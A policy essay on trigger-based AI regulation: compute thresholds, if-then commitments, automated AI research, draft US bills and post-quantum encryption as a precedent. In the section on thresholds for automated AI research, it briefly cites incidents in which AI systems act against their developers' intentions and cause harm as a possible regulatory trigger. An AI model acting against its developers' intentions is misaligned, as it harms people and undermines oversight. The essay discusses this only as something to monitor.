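Many AI rules have used computing power as their trigger. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (individual calculations). Regulators like this measure because developers can estimate it before training starts and because models trained with more computing power have tended to be more capable.

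Epoch AI, in an undated count, identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that threshold. Developers often keep the figures secret, so Epoch AI estimated some from benchmark results, and it did not count modified versions of the same model separately. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the threshold by the end of 2028. If each took two weeks to evaluate, 300 models would take one team more than 11 years. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to handle many models or raise the threshold over time.

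Raising the computing-power threshold would not solve every problem. Suppose legislators set it at the amount used in the largest current training run. The largest runs have grown about 4.5-fold a year, so at that rate they would use about 20 times the threshold two years later. Efficiency would also improve. At the threefold annual gain that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, a developer could match the original model after two years with a ninth of the computing power. The rule would then cover models far behind the leaders but miss some new models as capable as those it was written for. The law firm Cravath (2026) makes a similar point about efficiency and doubts that definitions based on such thresholds are sustainable.

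A fixed threshold for training computing power will not work for long, and how the threshold should change depends on the rule's purpose. If any model above a certain ability is dangerous, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient, and the number of regulated models should rise as more developers reach that ability. If the aim is to watch for new dangers, the rule should cover the most advanced models, for example every model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power of the largest run. That threshold would rise automatically as the largest run grew.

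The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law, and it can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. But officials still have to notice that the threshold is out of date and agree on a better one. A law could make these updates more reliable by requiring a review on a fixed date, or whenever the number of covered models doubles.

### If-then commitments

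Several AI companies have made if-then commitments, in which they promise to take a specific precaution, such as tighter security, if a model reaches a specific dangerous capability. A company doesn't need to predict when a model will reach that capability, but it does need to test for it and have the precaution ready.

The evidence needed to trigger a measure depends on the measure. Sarma and colleagues recommend that security measures respond to what a model has been shown to do, even before its release, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Help for displaced workers can wait until effects on jobs appear. Research funding should not depend on a trigger, because research programmes take years to mature and stopping and starting them is costly.

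Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Under the new version of its policy, according to Mengesha and colleagues, any slowdown depends on rivals taking measures that others can verify.

The same policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress, and an observed or expected speed-up is enough to meet it. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

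Acting on expectations makes sense when a safeguard takes time to put in place, because a company that waits to observe the threshold will be well past it before the safeguard works. However, outsiders cannot check an expectation the way they can repeat a test of an existing model. METR, which had seen internal evidence, said in November that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A company that can declare a threshold met early can also declare it late, so an outside evaluator with access to the evidence is a useful check on both.

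### Thresholds for automated AI research

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI development. The letter did not define pacing. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US think tank Institute for Progress, proposes turning pacing into an if-then rule.

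The government would identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power to other work, such as making AI research safer, strengthening society's defences, or getting existing AI into wider use. AI could still advance much faster than it does today, because the rule would limit only the most dangerous research.

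Fist and colleagues think thresholds could help people who disagree about the pace of AI research to compromise. People who expect a bottleneck give up little by accepting a rule that applies only if research speeds up, which they think will never happen, and people who fear a speed-up get a plan before it arrives. The two camps may still fail to agree on where to set the threshold, since a low one would affect both and a high one might take effect too late.

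They ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, to develop the thresholds. They give a few examples, which they stress are not proposals. One is a set rate of improvement on tests that models have not yet mastered. Another is AI that finds efficient ways to break a widely used encryption system such as RSA or AES. A third is a series of incidents in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and cause more than a set amount of harm.

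The guidelines would also cover how much people must oversee automated research and how a company could shift its resources without going out of business. Fist and colleagues do not think current automation justifies using such a rule, but they want the plan ready because there may be no time to write one during a sudden acceleration. They also recommend a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, which would help address other AI risks even if the acceleration never came.

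### Eighteen months in a draft law

As of 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July would require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and regularly send the department confidential assessments of the risks from models they use internally. The act sets no binding federal safety standards.

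The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The wait is longer than in two state laws but shorter than the one for incident reporting under the EU's AI Act:

| Law or draft | Time from adoption to effect | Growth in task length if it doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
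|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB-53 | 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| New York's RAISE Act | 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | 18 months | 6 times | 32 times |
| EU incident reporting | 26 months | 13 times | 150 times |

At the recent pace, a time horizon of 27 hours would double five times in 18 months, reaching 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. The 18-month wait would begin only once the draft became law, so the total lead time is longer.

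A 32-fold increase in task length does not mean a 32-fold increase in risk. Suppose a model's odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length. Its chance of completing a task then rises by an amount that depends heavily on the task:

| Time a person would need | Chance with a 27-hour time horizon | Chance with an 864-hour time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 99.9% |
| 40 hours | 40% | 96% |
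| 1,000 hours | 2.6% | 46% |

The model can already carry out a cyberattack that takes an expert an hour, so further progress hardly changes its chance of success. For an attack that takes an expert 1,000 hours, further progress makes the model about 18 times as likely to succeed. The harm also depends on whether anyone attempts the attack and whether defenders have used similar models to fix the weakness first. Some dangerous projects include laboratory work, which a time horizon for software does not measure. Legislators should therefore treat the 32-fold figure as a warning that evaluators will face very different models, and estimate the risk of each threat separately.

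Congress could reduce the problem by staggering when measures start. Companies could begin reporting within weeks, because many already collect the information, while the regulator recruited its evaluators. The law could also say that a measure takes effect after 18 months or when a public model passes a stated test, whichever comes first. Including the test would help only if the regulator had prepared enough to start early.

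### Encryption standards that were ready in time

Cryptographers have already done this kind of long-term planning for quantum computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects the internet. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked researchers to propose replacements, although the quantum computers of the time were far too small to be a threat. NIST published the first three standards in August 2024.

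The mathematician Michele Mosca had described the timing with a simple rule. Suppose data must stay secret for x years, switching to new encryption takes y years, and a code-breaking computer is z years away. An organisation is already late if

x + y > z

Plans to replace encryption should account for how long data must stay secret, because an attacker can copy encrypted messages now and read them once a computer can break the encryption. A hospital that must protect records for 20 years and needs five years to switch should start 25 years before such a computer arrives.

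On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on weaknesses their AI models had found in current cryptography. They said that the newer US post-quantum standards were unaffected and that the public faced no immediate threat. Both companies moved their own switch to those standards up to the first half of 2027. Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

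NIST's preparation for one threat proved useful against another. If it had waited for the AI discovery and then taken the same eight years, the first standards would have arrived in 2034. The forecast that justified the work could be wrong about the date, and even the cause, as long as it was right that the world relied on a few mathematical problems and would need years to replace them.

NIST also chose standards that rest on different kinds of mathematics and later picked another method as a backup. This precaution was sensible, since in 2022 researchers broke one of the remaining candidates in about an hour on an ordinary computer. AI may yet find weaknesses in the new standards too.

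Once a standard exists, every bank, government and software company still has to adopt it. The White House estimated in 2024 that switching US federal systems would cost about $7.1 billion by 2035. Agreeing on the standards took years but cost far less, so it was the right part to do early. A single success does not prove that early preparation is usually worthwhile, since few people write about standards for dangers that never appeared.

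### Triggers that are hard to measure

A trigger fails if people cannot agree on whether its condition has been met. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should rethink their assumptions about slow progress once AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. By October 2026, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's code, which would put the company past that mark, but only about 12% of its code changes needed no human help, which would put it far below.

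The encryption example from Fist and colleagues raises a similar problem. Four months after they published it, Anthropic and OpenAI announced their discovery but named no algorithms. According to Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the research did not break RSA-2048, a widely used form of RSA encryption. Officials who knew the details might be able to tell whether such a threshold had been crossed, but the public could not.

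*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes better measures of how much AI research and development is automated. Companies could track how their researchers spend their time, the split of spending between staff and computing power, and how often AI errors escape human review. No measure is reliable alone, so the paper recommends reading them together. For example, it would be worrying if a company let AI make more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in the AI's work. Some of the data are commercially sensitive, so companies might share them only with auditors or the government.

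Requiring more than one indicator to go off before acting can also reduce false alarms. Suppose three indicators each have a 10% chance of going off by mistake and an 80% chance of going off when they should. If any one is enough to trigger action, the chance of a false alarm is 27% and the chance of catching a real event is 99%. If at least two must go off, the figures are 3% and 90%. A light measure, such as an extra review, could use the first rule, and a burdensome restriction could use the second. The calculation assumes that the indicators' errors are independent, which may not be true if all three come from the same company.

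### Promises under competition

Anthropic's change of policy in February supports the view that companies do not keep voluntary promises when they face competition. A company that pauses alone loses customers and staff to rivals, who may build the dangerous AI anyway. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a company with duties to shareholders cannot accept those losses. A promise to pause only if rivals do the same is more realistic, but no company will slow down if each waits for the others.

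A law that applies to every company can solve this within one country. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Even 90 days is shorter than one doubling takes at the recent pace, but it is several times as long as METR needs to evaluate a model. The wait would begin whenever such a model appeared, so legislators would not have to forecast the date.

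Foreign competitors are harder to bind, because each country needs to know that the others are complying. Fist and colleagues describe several ways to check. Meters could record a data centre's power use, which differs between training a model and running one. Inspectors could also rerun a small sample of the data centre's calculations to see whether they match what the operator declared. But the technology is immature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people work on it worldwide. International triggers will depend on intrusive inspections or trust until the technology matures, which is a reason to fund this work well before anyone needs it.

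### Powers that outlast their reason

Some critics worry more about how governments will use the powers attached to triggers than about the triggers being too weak. Sarma and colleagues note that the harms of preparing too much are harder to see than those of preparing too little. Complicated rules favour large companies over start-ups, and nobody can count the research that people decided not to do. Almost any precaution can also seem worthwhile when compared with a possible catastrophe.

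Governments can also use a power for an unintended purpose. In June 2026, a US executive order set up a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to top AI models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

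The episode supports both sides. It shows how far officials can stretch a power, which is a reason to be careful about granting new ones. It also shows that a government without a specific law may act anyway, using the powers it already has. A written trigger could limit officials as well as authorise them, if they had to publish the evidence that its conditions had been met and a court could review it.

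Triggers can also end restrictions. Suppose a regulator requires government approval for models above a certain level of ability. The law could drop the requirement for any kind of model that had passed, say, 20 consecutive evaluations without a serious finding, and end the whole scheme after three years unless legislators renewed it. The Environment Agency's reviews halved one estimate of damage while bringing other deadlines forward. A regulator that can only tighten its rules cannot respond when an estimate of damage falls.
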